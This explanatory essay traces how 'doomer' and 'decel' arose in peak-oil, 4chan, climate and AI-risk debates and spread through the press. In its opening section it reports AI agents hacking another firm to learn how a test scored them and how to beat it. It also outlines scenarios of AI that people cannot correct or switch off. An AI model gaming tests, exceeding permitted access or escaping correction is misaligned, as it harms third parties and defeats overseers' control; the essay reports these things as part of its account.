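# "Doomer" and "decel": how two insults for people worried about AI risk arose, spread and worked

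## What do "doomer" and "decel" mean, and whom do they fit?

"Doomer" and "decel" are dismissive names for people who worry about where artificial intelligence is heading. A doomer, in this usage, thinks that AI may cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe. A decel (short for "decelerationist" or "deceleration") wants AI companies to slow down. Both words started as online slang and later appeared in newspapers, investors' essays and government speeches. People use them loosely, and can apply the same word to a safety researcher at an AI company and to a campaigner who wants to shut that company down.

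The worry is usually called AI existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or permanently destroys humanity's prospects. An AI system could do this without hating anyone, by pursuing a goal people gave it in a way they would never have allowed. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) describes a small example from that summer, when about 700 AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, hacked into another firm. Outside investigators found that the agents did so mainly to learn how a test scored them and how to beat it, according to SMARTmania's Czech article *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

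In this argument, catastrophe would also require much more capable systems and people who have handed them much more power. David Krueger, who runs Evitable, a nonprofit that works on large-scale AI risks, told the Los Angeles Times that people have already begun handing over power, including decisions about whom to kill in war. If a future system outclassed people at hacking, science and planning, and its goal differed from theirs, they might be unable to correct it or switch it off. The worst outcome is extinction. In the other, which researchers call disempowerment, people survive but permanently lose their say over the future.

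Sceptics press hardest on how an AI would actually kill everyone. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, suggests that a much smarter system could trick a person into building and releasing a deadly virus. Eric Xing, a machine learning professor who also holds a doctorate in microbiology, replies that such work is like assembling Lego without instructions, where one misplaced piece ruins the whole. Larsen's scenario explains who would do the physical work, but it doesn't resolve Xing's doubt about the instructions. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, objects more generally that nobody can prove or disprove a claim with so few details.

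### Three terms from the argument

People on all sides state their position as a p(doom), a personal estimate of the probability that AI leads to such a catastrophe. The number is less exact than it sounds, because one person may mean extinction within ten years and another any permanent loss of control within a century. It is also a poor guide to mood. AISafety.info's *What is "p(doom)"?* recounts that Lina Khan, as chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist and then put her figure at 15%.

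Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources, and some of its donors fund work on AI risk. It gained prominence in Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area in the late 2000s, according to TechTarget's *Beyond AI doomerism*. Many of its members believe the long-term future deserves priority, so they put threats to humanity's survival first.

Supporters of effective accelerationism (e/acc), an online movement that began in 2022, want AI and other technology developed as fast as possible. Spencer Kaplan, a Yale anthropologist who studies the AI community, told TechTarget that in the accelerationist view even human extinction would be a good thing, because intelligence itself would advance in the universe. Not every supporter need go that far, but the position shows that someone can believe AI is a mortal danger without favoring caution.

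### What the definitions cover

Cambridge Dictionary's *New words* (2024), a blog post from 29 July that year, defines a "decel" as someone who believes both that AI and other new technologies are moving so fast that they will probably cause "very serious problems" and that progress "should be deliberately slowed down". The entry does not mark the word as an insult. It also does not mention extinction, so someone who wants slower progress because they expect mass unemployment fits the definition, whatever they think about human survival.

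The example sentence under the entry applies the word to a far weaker position than wanting deliberate delay. It comes from a TechCrunch article of November 2023, which uses the word for signatories of an open letter. The letter proposed a pause in AI research past the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. According to TechCrunch, these decels still favour building new AI and "just want to be more careful about it".

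"Doomer" stretches further. AISafety.info's *What is an "AI doomer"?*, an explainer by a team of specialists and volunteers, separates these senses:

1. The chance that AI wipes out humanity is real enough to deserve attention, and to justify giving something up to reduce it. Many AI researchers, policy analysts and heads of AI companies hold this view.
2. AI-caused extinction is highly probable, though still worth trying to prevent. The explainer's example is Eliezer Yudkowsky and others at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation.
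3. AI-caused extinction is inevitable, so that prevention is not even worth an attempt. This is the sense familiar from arguments about climate change, and AISafety.info calls it uncommon where AI is concerned.

Some speakers use "doomer" more loosely, applying it to the prediction that AI will put artists out of work, or even to the belief that AI will never amount to much, which is nearly the opposite of the fear the word usually names. Others use it for anyone gloomy about technology in general, although many people called doomers are optimistic about every technology except AI. TechTarget uses "AI doomerism" more narrowly, for a particularly extreme subset of those who worry about existential risk, which would exclude most doomers in the first sense.

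### A probability, an attitude and a policy

Both labels blur three separate questions: how likely a catastrophe is, whether anyone can do anything about it, and what companies and governments should do. An answer to one does not settle the others, as three invented people illustrate.

Marta puts her p(doom) at 10%. She works in AI, wants companies to go on building it, and supports a law that would make them test new models for dangerous abilities before release. Opponents of that law could call her a doomer for her estimate and a decel for supporting the tests. "Doomer" fits her only in the mildest of AISafety.info's senses, which also fits the heads of AI companies. "Decel" fits if it means someone who wants more care, as in the TechCrunch sentence. It doesn't fit under the Cambridge definition, because she does not think disaster is likely and any delay would be a side effect of the tests.

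Tom puts the risk from AI at 95% and wants an international ban on AI systems more capable than people. People will call him both a "doomer" and a "decel", and both names fit fairly well, although "decel" understates his position because he wants developers to stop rather than just slow down. "Doomer" is misleading about his attitude because it suggests that he has given up. He spends his evenings writing to legislators, which he would hardly do if he thought nothing could help.

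Irene believes that AI will kill everyone and that no law or research programme can prevent it, and she wants nothing done. "Decel" is wrong for her because she asks nobody to slow down, and on policy she would vote the same way as an effective accelerationist. "Doomer" fits her better than it fits Marta or Tom, and people would call her one if she spoke up. But she doesn't obstruct anyone, so people who want fast development have little reason to call her anything. "Doomer" may well be used most often for people it describes badly.

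This blurring can lead critics to tell Marta that doom is not inevitable, which she already accepts, without answering her actual claim that a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe justifies mandatory tests. *some reasons to not say doomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues more broadly that the word generally leads people to think less clearly.

In practice, "doomer" covers people with different views and hides those differences. In a series of filmed interviews that SMARTmania describes, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction at 10% or more, which he finds absurdly high. He stays in his job because he believes his work lowers it. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the odds to a coin toss and says the companies could stop unilaterally. Nate Soares, MIRI's president, told Scripps News that the most likely outcome is that literally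 everyone dies.

Rob Bensinger has proposed a more exact vocabulary, which AISafety.info reproduces. It sorts people by p(doom) alone: "AGI risk fractionalists" below 2%, "AGI-wary" from about 2% to 20%, "AGI-alarmed" from about 20% to 80%, and "AGI-grim" above that. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, means roughly a system that matches or exceeds people in all areas.) Separate terms describe what someone wants done about building AGI. Marta would be AGI-wary and Tom AGI-grim. According to AISafety.info, none of these alternatives has caught on. The likely reason is that terms such as "AGI risk fractionalist" don't work well as insults.

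### How many researchers would count as doomers?

A survey of AI researchers gives a rough idea of how many people each sense would cover. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* is the fourth round of a series that began in 2016. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The central question was how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the results, gives a mean answer of 18.3% and a median of 10%. Across three versions of the question (1,489 answers in all), the mean was 18.2%; 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% at least 25%.

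If a 10% chance is enough to make a danger worth attention and some sacrifice, about half of the respondents are doomers in AISafety.info's mildest sense. A lower threshold, such as the 2% at which Bensinger's "wary" band begins, could only increase that share.

For the second sense, in which extinction is highly probable, the reported figures give only an upper limit. Anyone above 50% must belong to the 26% who gave at least 25%, so this group is at most about a quarter of respondents. A higher threshold allows a tighter limit, because very high answers would raise the mean. If x is the share who answered 80% or more, and everyone else gave the lowest number that the published shares allow, then 0.80x + 0.25(0.26 − x) + 0.10 × 0.25 cannot exceed the mean of 0.182, so x is at most about 0.17. The true share of people as grim as Tom is almost certainly smaller, because the other respondents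 are unlikely to have all given the lowest possible answers.

These figures can't be used to identify fatalists like Irene, because a person's probability estimate doesn't show whether they have lost hope. But 72% of respondents wanted more or much more AI safety research, which suggests that most of them had not despaired.

As for decels, AI Impacts asked which global pace of development would make respondents most optimistic about the next five years. Portfolio reports 34% for a slower pace (9% for much slower), 29% for the current one and 34% for a faster one. By comparison, 51% gave at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If the 34% and the 51% come from the same group of respondents, at least 17 in every 100 are doomers in the mild sense who did not choose a slower pace. Calling all mild-sense doomers decels would therefore mislabel at least a third of them.

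The previous edition of AI Impacts' survey, in 2023, had answers from 2,778 researchers. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The median was the much-quoted "5% or more". Individual estimates in one of the largest surveys of AI researchers ranged from 0% to 100%, as *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) notes, so a median should not be read as a consensus.

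These shares deserve caution, because only about 10% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted for the latest edition replied. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list. The wording of the questions is also disputed. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to the 2023 edition after reading the questions. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of them took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". If other sceptics declined for the same reason, the remaining respondents would lean towards higher estimates. It is unknown how many did, and anyone who took part was free to answer zero.

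When another study asked more than 4,000 AI researchers openly about their concerns, only 3% named existential risk as the main one, according to Portfolio. Someone can give catastrophe a one-in-ten chance and still worry more about deepfakes. "Doomer" could therefore describe half the field if it means people who take the risk seriously, but only a small fraction if it means people who consider it their main concern.

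### Who says "doomer" of whom

Few of the people "doomer" is supposed to describe seem to have chosen the word, whereas the e/acc movement chose its own name. TechTarget says that people sometimes call themselves doomers, but Kaplan, an anthropologist who had spent time among AI safety researchers in the Bay Area, said he had never heard any of them do so. This is one person's experience in one region, so there may be exceptions elsewhere.

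Brian Green, director of technology ethics at Santa Clara University's Markkula Center for Applied Ethics, told TechTarget that effective accelerationists are among the main users of "doomer" and use it to dismiss people with concerns about AI risk. He called the word "a group signifier". Using it shows that the speaker sides with the accelerationists and places the target in the other camp. On that account, a speaker can use it without knowing whether the target puts the risk at 10% or 95%.

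## Where did the two words come from?

"Doomer" is older than the argument about AI. By 2006, people who expected the world to run short of oil were calling themselves and each other doomers, and the word was later used in a 4chan cartoon and in the climate debate. "Decel" came from the AI argument itself. The word only makes sense if someone else wants to accelerate, and the movement for acceleration began in 2022.

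### Oil

Peak oil is the point at which world oil production reaches its maximum and begins to fall. In the 2000s some of the people who worried about it expected industrial civilisation to end. Matt Savinar argued on his website, Life After the Oil Crash, that production would decline long before the oil ran out, and that switching to other sources would itself take energy that nobody could spare. Because modern farming depends on fossil fuels, he predicted that billions of people would die of hunger or in wars over what was left.

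In *Confessions of an Ex-Doomer*, posted on the blog Peak Oil Debunked on 6 July 2006, a writer calling himself Doctor Doom recalls reading Savinar's site and falling into "a black despair". He writes that he became a doomer, or "sort-of" one, and soon learned that there were at least two kinds. Both believed that modern life was certain to end, but fatalists thought nothing could help, while "powerdowners" wanted to wind industrial society down and seemed to look forward to the farming age that would follow.

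Then he changed his mind. He decided that people could waste much less energy and that machines that run on oil could run on something else. Building efficient cars needn't use extra energy, he reasoned, because they would be built instead of inefficient ones. And several energy sources together might replace oil even if no single one could. By the end of the post he uses "doomer" for the people he has left behind, calling their view dogma and comparing it to a doomsday cult. One commenter writes of the "Cult of Doomerism". So in 2006 people were already using the word both to describe themselves and as an insult, and sometimes the same person did both. The doomers called anyone who didn't think collapse was inevitable an optimist; Doctor Doom preferred "realist".

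The press found people who were content to be called doomers. In March 2008 the Globe and Mail, a Toronto newspaper, reported on Paul Chefurka, a Canadian who called himself a doomer. On his website, he urged readers to eat lower on the food chain, adapt their homes and consider not having children. Chris Lisle, a US Army Ranger, advised his fellow doomers to keep a positive attitude. Both men gave practical advice, so neither fits the image of someone who has given up.

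Critics also used "doomster". Fabius Maximus' *Peak Oil Doomsters debunked, end of civilization called off*, a blog post from May 2008, mockingly applies the word to Savinar's argument, although the writer calls the title absurd and concedes that peak oil could bring two decades of severe economic pain. The post appeared two years after Doctor Doom's, but that doesn't show that "doomster" is the newer word.

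The people who used "doomer" dismissively were often worried about oil themselves. In *Meet The Doomers*, Bull (2009) wrote for a local website that had covered peak oil at length. He told readers who thought the site was "nuts" on the subject to look at the doomers, and quoted a Toronto Star article that named Savinar and the writer James Howard Kunstler as "high priests of the doomer set". The comparison made the website look moderate. People who accept part of a gloomy forecast can have that reason to point at those who accept more of it, and some people worried about AI later did the same.

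In all these uses, "doomer" still mainly meant someone who predicted that industrial society would collapse, whatever their mood or habits.

### A cartoon and a climate essay

*Doomer*, an entry in the online encyclopedia of internet jokes Know Your Meme, traces the cartoon to 16 September 2018, when an anonymous user posted it on the business board of 4chan, a message board. (Some accounts say it first appeared on another 4chan board, /r9k/, but Know Your Meme dates its arrival there to a day later.) The cartoon depicts a depressed 23-year-old man who has "no hope of career advancement", drinks too much and is at high risk of opioid addiction. The joke spread quickly enough for Know Your Meme to open its entry three days after the first post.

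The drawing was a version of Wojak, a simple cartoon face that 4chan users adapt to mock different types of people. They already had a "30-Year-Old Boomer", and the doomer was his younger, sadder counterpart. The rhyme alone could have suggested the name to someone who had never heard of the oil forums, and there is no evidence that the cartoon's creator took the word from Savinar's readers.

Whatever its source, the cartoon gave "doomer" a personality. A peak-oil doomer could be cheerful and well prepared, but the 4chan doomer is a young man whose bleak outlook is bound up with his drinking and his failure at work, so a listener can treat his view of the future as a symptom of his personal problems. 4chan users also used the cartoon to talk about their own depression, so it was not purely an insult. Two months later somebody posted a companion figure, the "24 Year Old Go-Getter", who had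 put the doomer way of life behind him. In that pair of drawings, a doomer stops being one by pulling himself together, without anyone having to show him that he was wrong about the world.

Debate about climate change brought the word "doomer" to a wider public. It was already in use in environmental arguments by 2014, when critics of the English writer Paul Kingsnorth, who had co-written a manifesto against the idea of progress, were calling him and his sympathisers doomers. In September 2019 the novelist Jonathan Franzen published an essay in the New Yorker, "What if We Stopped Pretending?", which argued that people could no longer avert a climate catastrophe. Commentary on the essay introduced "doomer" to readers who had never seen 4chan. The essay was also popular in online groups whose members accepted the name, including a Facebook group called Near Term Human Extinction Support Group.

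The sharpest attack came a few months later and had a different target, the paper *Deep Adaptation* by Jem Bendell, a professor of sustainability. The paper claimed that a near-term breakdown of civilisation was unavoidable and that people should prepare to live with it. Readers had downloaded it more than half a million times by March 2020. The climate scientist Michael Mann called it "pseudo-scientific nonsense". He also argued that its "doomist framing" would lead people to the same inaction as denying climate change outright. A reader could accept this second charge without deciding whether the paper was nonsense, because even a forecast made in good faith could do harm if people who believed it stopped trying.

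The anonymous blogger Doctor Doom had made this argument before Mann, warning in 2006 that people who believed in an unavoidable powerdown might "bring it about simply by surrendering to it". But Mann was a prominent scientist who wanted stronger action on climate, and he was criticising people who seemed to be on his own side.

Few people worried about AI are fatalists, as AISafety.info notes, so the charge of fatalism fits them badly. The word still suggests despair when applied to AI, but the complaint has reversed. Critics accuse climate doomers of making others give up on policies the critics want, whereas accelerationists object that AI doomers do too much, by pushing for policies accelerationists don't want and getting in the way of people who want to build.

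### The first AI doomers

LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the early argument about AI risk, is a natural place to look for the first uses of either word. In April 2022, Yudkowsky posted an essay there, usually called "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity would not figure out how to make AI safe, and that since survival was unattainable, people should aim to help humanity "die with slightly more dignity".

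Yudkowsky measured dignity in humanity's log odds of survival, where the odds are the chance of surviving divided by the chance of not surviving. If a project raised the chance from 0.1% to 0.2%, the odds would go from 1 to 999 to 1 to 499. That almost exactly doubles them, and each doubling counts as one "bit" of dignity. Someone trying to earn dignity would therefore do whatever most improved the odds, however bad they were, rather than surrender. Yudkowsky's forecast was as bleak as Savinar's, but he advised people to keep working and rejected the suggestion that he wanted them to stop fighting a hopeless battle. He did say he was taking some time partly off.

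Some readers mainly noticed the essay's bleakness. One commenter was a little disappointed that Yudkowsky would "resort to doomposting". Later that month, a LessWrong user who had just asked why humanity was as doomed as Yudkowsky believed posted *Convince me that humanity isn't doomed by AGI* (2022). Most people who answered wrote about "doom" and never called anybody a doomer. One reported that three AI safety researchers at a recent effective altruism conference in London had seemed to put the chance of extinction at roughly 10–30%. Another thought that a prediction of 99% or more was "jumping the gun".

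A third respondent did use the word, saying that "the AI doomer side" had a complicated argument with a lot of mathematics and hand-waving, and resembled people who would once have wanted to ban the printing press. The respondent also mentioned the "negative reputation of doomerism" and blamed it largely on doomers' arguments being longer and more exciting than their opponents', but added that dismissing all predictions of doom would be a mistake, because doom is important.

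The thread dates from the week of 10 April 2022, but the answer may be later, because people can add answers to old threads. It is probably not the first use of the term. "Doomer" had been common slang for years by then, and adding "AI" to it was an obvious step. The writer also treats doomerism as something that already has a reputation, which would be odd if the term were new. An earlier use could easily turn up in Twitter posts from 2021 or before.

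Whoever used the word first, the early users don't divide neatly into insiders and opponents. The person who wrote that answer opposed the doomers, but was arguing with them on their own forum and said which part of their case deserved attention. In March 2023, Yudkowsky's *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, published in Time magazine, called for AI development to be shut down. Afterwards, a LessWrong reader disagreed with "AI doomers" but did not consider the risk "a non-issue". The reader put the chance of ruin at about 1%, "not 10%, let alone the 50%+" of Yudkowsky and those who agreed with him. For that reader, the estimate that makes someone a doomer seems to lie somewhere between 1% and 10%.

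The title of a post on Astral Codex Ten, a blog that many LessWrong readers follow, treats being a doomer as a matter of degree, so its author could be somewhat of a doomer but less so than other people. Here the word distinguishes between people who all take the danger seriously, much as it had distinguished Bull's website from Savinar. By 2023, some AI safety staff in Berkeley were also using it neutrally.

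One effective altruist who wanted more work on AI safety also worried about morale, fearing that the movement's "doomer levels" were so high that its members would do nothing and leave the future of AI to others. Mann's complaint about the climate was similar.

Outsiders were harsher. In *AI doomers will doom us*, a personal blog post, Haldar describes an "AI doomer movement" whose "bible" is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Haldar traces the movement to longtermism, the view that the far future has great moral weight, and cites the book's estimate that 10^58 minds, biological or digital, could live in the reachable universe before it runs down. If preserving that many possible lives is the highest duty, almost any sacrifice now could look justified. This is a serious objection to one argument for caution, but it doesn't apply to the fear that AI will kill the people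 alive today. The religious comparison was familiar from the oil debate, where there had been talk of a cult and high priests. It suggests that doomers hold their opinion on faith, and it presents people who share a worry as members of an organisation with a doctrine.

By the time *some reasons to not say doomer* appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum, its author had the impression that people who meet the criteria for being doomers used the word of themselves much less often than outsiders did. The author accepts that the term may have started without malice, but thinks it now recalls "boomer", as in the dismissive "OK boomer". Many people who say it mean no insult. The author understands why people on Twitter, where space is short, would prefer a single word to "person with high P(Doom) who is worried about AI", and suggests "AI pessimist" as a plainer alternative.

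Not everyone accepted "AI pessimist" as a substitute. One LessWrong user used "doomer" for a whole cluster of beliefs associated with MIRI, and objected that "AI pessimist" captured only one of them. Another complained that Yudkowsky's campaign to replace "AI safety" with "AI notkilleveryoneism", which hardly anybody adopted, had left the movement without a name its own members endorsed. This critic argued that if a movement spends tens of millions of dollars a year on a political programme, somebody will name it. "Doomer" probably stuck partly because it was short, everyone already knew it, and the people it described had not agreed on anything better.

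### e/acc and "decel"

Accelerationism comes mainly from the British philosopher Nick Land, whose theories concern capitalism and the collapse of societies. By 2022 his followers on Twitter had split into camps with names such as "left/acc", "right/acc" and "u/acc" (for "unconditional"). "E/acc" followed the same pattern, with an "e" meant to mock effective altruism.

The earliest known references to e/acc date from 31 May and 1 June 2022, according to Know Your Meme's *e/acc (Effective Accelerationism)*. Three Twitter users, including Beff Jezos, claimed credit for "inventing a new philosophy with the boys". On 31 May another of the three, writing as "swarthy", published a newsletter that defined the idea at length and said it differed from effective altruism and right/acc. Beff Jezos and a second pseudonymous writer, Bayeslord, published the better-known statement of its principles on 10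 July.

The group was small at first. The tweets that Know Your Meme highlights from that June and October each had about 170 to 200 likes several months later. By late 2023, Beff Jezos had about 67,000 followers, and well-known investors had added "e/acc" to their profile names. Forbes then revealed that he was Guillaume Verdon, a former quantum computing engineer at Google who had founded an AI hardware company.

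The manifesto claims that the engine of "technocapitalism" cannot be stopped, citing the second law of thermodynamics. Michelle Santiago Cortés's *E/acc rising* quotes passages that describe the universe as a process of optimisation that creates ever-expanding life, and say that "going back is not an option". On this view, someone who asks for a delay is resisting nature, which leaves little room for an opponent to have a reasonable policy. It also raises the awkward question of why the movement needs to campaign against people who supposedly can't succeed.

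"Decel" names those people. WordToolSet's *Decel*, a dictionary entry drawn partly from Wiktionary, quotes a review of the film *Mountainhead* that lists "decel" among the rich characters' jargon. According to another of its examples, e/acc posters began sharing manifestos in the summer of 2022 against effective altruists and their fellow "decels". That example is a later writer's description of 2022 and may use a later word, so it doesn't establish that "decel" is as old as the movement. The earliest firmly dated use is in the November 2023 TechCrunch article that Cambridge Dictionary quotes. The word had presumably circulated online for some time before a technology reporter used it, but it is unclear who coined it, and nothing ties it to Verdon or Bayeslord personally.

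Around December 2023, Santiago Cortés listed "decels" beside "AI doomers" and "safetycels" (people who put safety first). She defined decels as "de-accelerationists/de-growthers". Degrowth is a separate movement that wants rich economies to produce and consume less. Her definition groups someone who wants six more months of testing for one kind of software with someone who wants a smaller economy, so an opponent can respond to the call for testing by attacking degrowth.

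Green also argues that "doomer" marks which side the speaker is on. Similarly, Ruby Justice Thelot, who teaches design and media theory, described "e/acc" as an "identity wrapper" that lets technologists say they are doing something good and have a common enemy. Santiago Cortés identifies that enemy as doomers and safetycels. Daniel Bashir, a machine learning engineer Green interviewed, wished that people could have opinions without turning each one into an identity.

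"Safetycel" has also led to a guess that "decel" gets its sting from "incel". Short for "involuntary celibate", "incel" is the name of an online subculture of men who are bitter about their lack of sexual relationships, and as an insult it suggests somebody pathetic and resentful. "Decel" rhymes with it and ends in the same three letters, but those letters are there because somebody shortened "deceleration". "Safetycel" can't have arisen that way, because it isn't short for a longer word. Whoever made it added "-cel" as an ending for a kind of person, and must have taken that ending from either "incel" or "decel".

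If it came from "incel", at least some people in these circles heard that insult in words of this type, and probably in "decel" too. If it came from "decel", it shows only that "decel" was popular enough to copy. Neither WordToolSet nor Santiago Cortés mentions "incel", so the connection remains conjecture. Even if "decel" didn't come from "incel", the rhyme could still make it more unpleasant to be called, just as "doomer" came to remind people of "boomer", which the oil forums never intended.

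## How did the press take them up?

"Doomer" entered general news in 2023. In April a technology blog was using it as an insult, in June The Atlantic put "doomerism" in a headline, and in November business reporters used it to explain why OpenAI's board had fired the company's chief executive. "Decel" followed late in the year but spread less widely.

Reporters were covering the fear of extinction from AI before most of them had a word for the people who held it. In *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, published on 30 May, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) called 2023 the year that extinction risk from AI "went mainstream". Leading publications had covered it, the British prime minister's office had invoked it, and a White House strategy document mentioned it.

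Nobody appears to have published a yearly count of how often "AI doomer" appears in news archives or web searches. Without one, we can use individual articles to date the change, but we can't tell how fast the word spread or how common it became.

### April to October 2023

The earliest of these articles, *The AI Doomers’ Playbook*, is also one of the most hostile. Nirit Weiss-Blatt wrote the opinion piece for the technology policy blog Techdirt in mid-April. She complains that AI doomerism "is becoming mainstream thanks to mass media", citing Yudkowsky's article in Time and a New York Times essay co-written by Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology. She uses "doomer" in her own voice throughout, without quotation marks.

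Weiss-Blatt does define the word, partly because Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the AI industry, asked for a definition. Marcus doubted that robots would take over but feared that AI-written misinformation would undermine democracy, and he asked whether that made him a doomer. Weiss-Blatt answered with a checklist. By its criteria, a doomer makes up scenarios in which AI wipes out humanity, has no evidence for them and has consumed too much science fiction. He also says that AI must be stopped, that only he and a chosen few can stop it, and that frightened people should give him money. Adam Thierer, a technology policy analyst, added a seventh criterion, that doomers ignore trade-offs. Weiss-Blatt required all seven, and by that standard Marcus was not a doomer but Harris and Yudkowsky were.

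Nobody could meet this definition and be right, because its first item is that the scenarios are fake. It is also very narrow, since a researcher who puts the risk at 10%, gives reasons and asks for no money would not meet most of its items. But Weiss-Blatt's own list of doomers begins with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, who was selling AI and had no wish to stop it. Readers added more names in the comments, including Nick Bostrom and Elon Musk, without going through the checklist. One reader cited a new interview with Bostrom as another example of doomer coverage, and another replied that the interview was mainly about whether AIs might deserve moral concern.

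At the end of May, hundreds of executives and researchers, including Altman, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The Atlantic responded on 2 June with "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy" (Wong, 2023), which also circulated under the headline *Human Extinction Makes for Brilliant PR*. The text of the article never uses "doomer" or "doomerism". Editors usually write a magazine's headlines, so an editor probably decided that readers would understand "doomerism" without an explanation.

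Accelerationists also got unflattering coverage. On 7 October The Information, a technology news site, reported on e/acc under a headline that quoted the words "It's a cult". Critics had been making much the same comparison about doomers.

In October 2023, Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* described a debate among "deeply divided factions". Some feared the far future, some were alarmed by the chatbots and deepfakes of the day, and some were thinking about revenue. A month later, many reporters were describing just two groups.

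### The OpenAI board crisis

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but didn't elaborate. More than 700 of the company's 770 employees threatened to resign, and within days OpenAI agreed to reinstate him. In the meantime, reporters had to explain a surprising dismissal with very little information. They knew that some board members had ties to effective altruism and had heard rumours that the board thought Altman was moving too fast, and a fight between doomers and accelerationists would explain both.

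By Sunday, Fortune had published *Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023), about the reaction of Andreessen, a venture capitalist who sided with e/acc. The headline has "doomer" in quotation marks, but Lichtenberg opens by mentioning "the doomers" without them. A few paragraphs later he explains that doomers worry about AI "posing an existential risk to humanity".

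Lichtenberg also reproduced posts by accelerationists. Matt Parlmer, who runs a manufacturing company, told "doomer people" that everybody was now ready to "bounce you out of polite sane person company". Beff Jezos replied that no one would trust effective altruists and doomers again, and advised founders to choose boards friendly to e/acc. Both were threatening a reputational sanction, which is harm to someone's standing for what they say or do. The posts are good evidence that some people wanted doomers to lose influence, but not that anyone kept quiet as a result.

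The Economist also published its account that Sunday. *The Sam Altman drama points to a deeper split* (2023) introduces "doomers" in quotation marks as people who believe that unchecked AI poses an existential risk and therefore want stricter regulation. It calls their opponents "boomers". The quotation marks mostly disappear after that, and the article later turns "doomer" into an adjective, describing Microsoft as worried about safety "but not as doomery".

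The Economist added a commercial explanation, that doomers tended to be well-funded early movers with proprietary models, while boomers were more often smaller firms that were trying to catch up and preferred open-source software. This put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on the doomer side, although none of the companies that backed the extinction statement had paused its own work. That same weekend, Parlmer used "doomer" for people who had just tried to get in OpenAI's way, whereas The Economist also applied it to the companies that were furthest ahead.

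Emmett Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI after the board chose him as interim chief executive, did not fit either usage well. Dazed (2023), a culture magazine, found a post from that August in which he called himself a doomer and also "basically e/acc on literally everything" except the attempt to build human-level AI.

TechCrunch published a guide to "doomers" and "decels" during the same crisis, and other outlets went on explaining the words for months. The outlets differed in whether they said who used the words. Kevin Roose's New York Times column of 10 December, excerpted in a blog post called *Effective accelerationism* (2023), describes e/acc members' scorn for "the people they call 'decels' and 'doomers'", so readers can tell who uses the words and why. Prospect's *Two warring visions of artificial intelligence*, from early 2024, explains that thinkers who believe AI could destroy humanity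 "are known as 'doomers'". It keeps the quotation marks but doesn't say who uses the word, which makes it look like a neutral technical term.

Gulf Times' *Backlash to backlash* (2023), an opinion column from 26 December, comes closer to the accelerationists' own view. It defines a decel as anyone who is "standing in the way of progress". Using that definition means accepting that slowing AI down obstructs progress, which is what the two sides disagree about.

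Newspapers took up the words unevenly, rather than first quoting them, then explaining them and finally using them as their own. Weiss-Blatt was using "doomer" as an ordinary word eight months before Roose quoted it, while Dodds still put it in quotation marks in *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, published in the Independent in February 2024. Some of the difference comes from the kind of article, since opinion writers have more freedom than reporters.

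Comparing articles by the same writer partly avoids that problem. Matteo Wong's 2023 article on the subject for The Atlantic did not use the word "doomer". His August 2025 article for the magazine did. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (2025) refers to Yudkowsky as "the prominent AI doomer", without putting the term in quotation marks or explaining it. The Atlantic's summary of the article calls the industry's apocalyptic voices "harder to dismiss". By then a magazine could call people doomers and take them seriously in the same article. "Decel" doesn't show a comparable change. Roose and Gulf Times both put it in quotation marks and explained it, and it may have been too obscure to print any other way.

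### The other people who said "doomer"

Accelerationists and present-harm critics both spread the term. The critics hold that talk of extinction distracts from damage AI already does, and many of them had no sympathy for e/acc.

Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who studies ideas about human extinction, went from describing "doomer" as an insult to using it in about six months. In December 2023, in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres wrote that accelerationists used "doomers" and "decels" to denigrate cautious people. (Torres supposed that "decel" was a play on "incel", but this too was a guess.) By June 2024, in Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse*, Torres was using "doomers" throughout in their own voice. Torres had not joined the accelerationists, and had written in the Truthdig article that accelerationism and effective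 altruism would lie about an inch apart on a map of ideologies five feet across.

Present-harm critics point to damage AI has already done. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* lists wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, and argues that these are the real threat. In Wong's 2023 article, Deborah Raji, who studies algorithmic bias, says the "sci-fi narrative" distracts people from problems they could start working on today. Wong adds that algorithms mostly hurt marginalised communities, whose injuries are easier to ignore, whereas the end of civilisation would also hurt the privileged.

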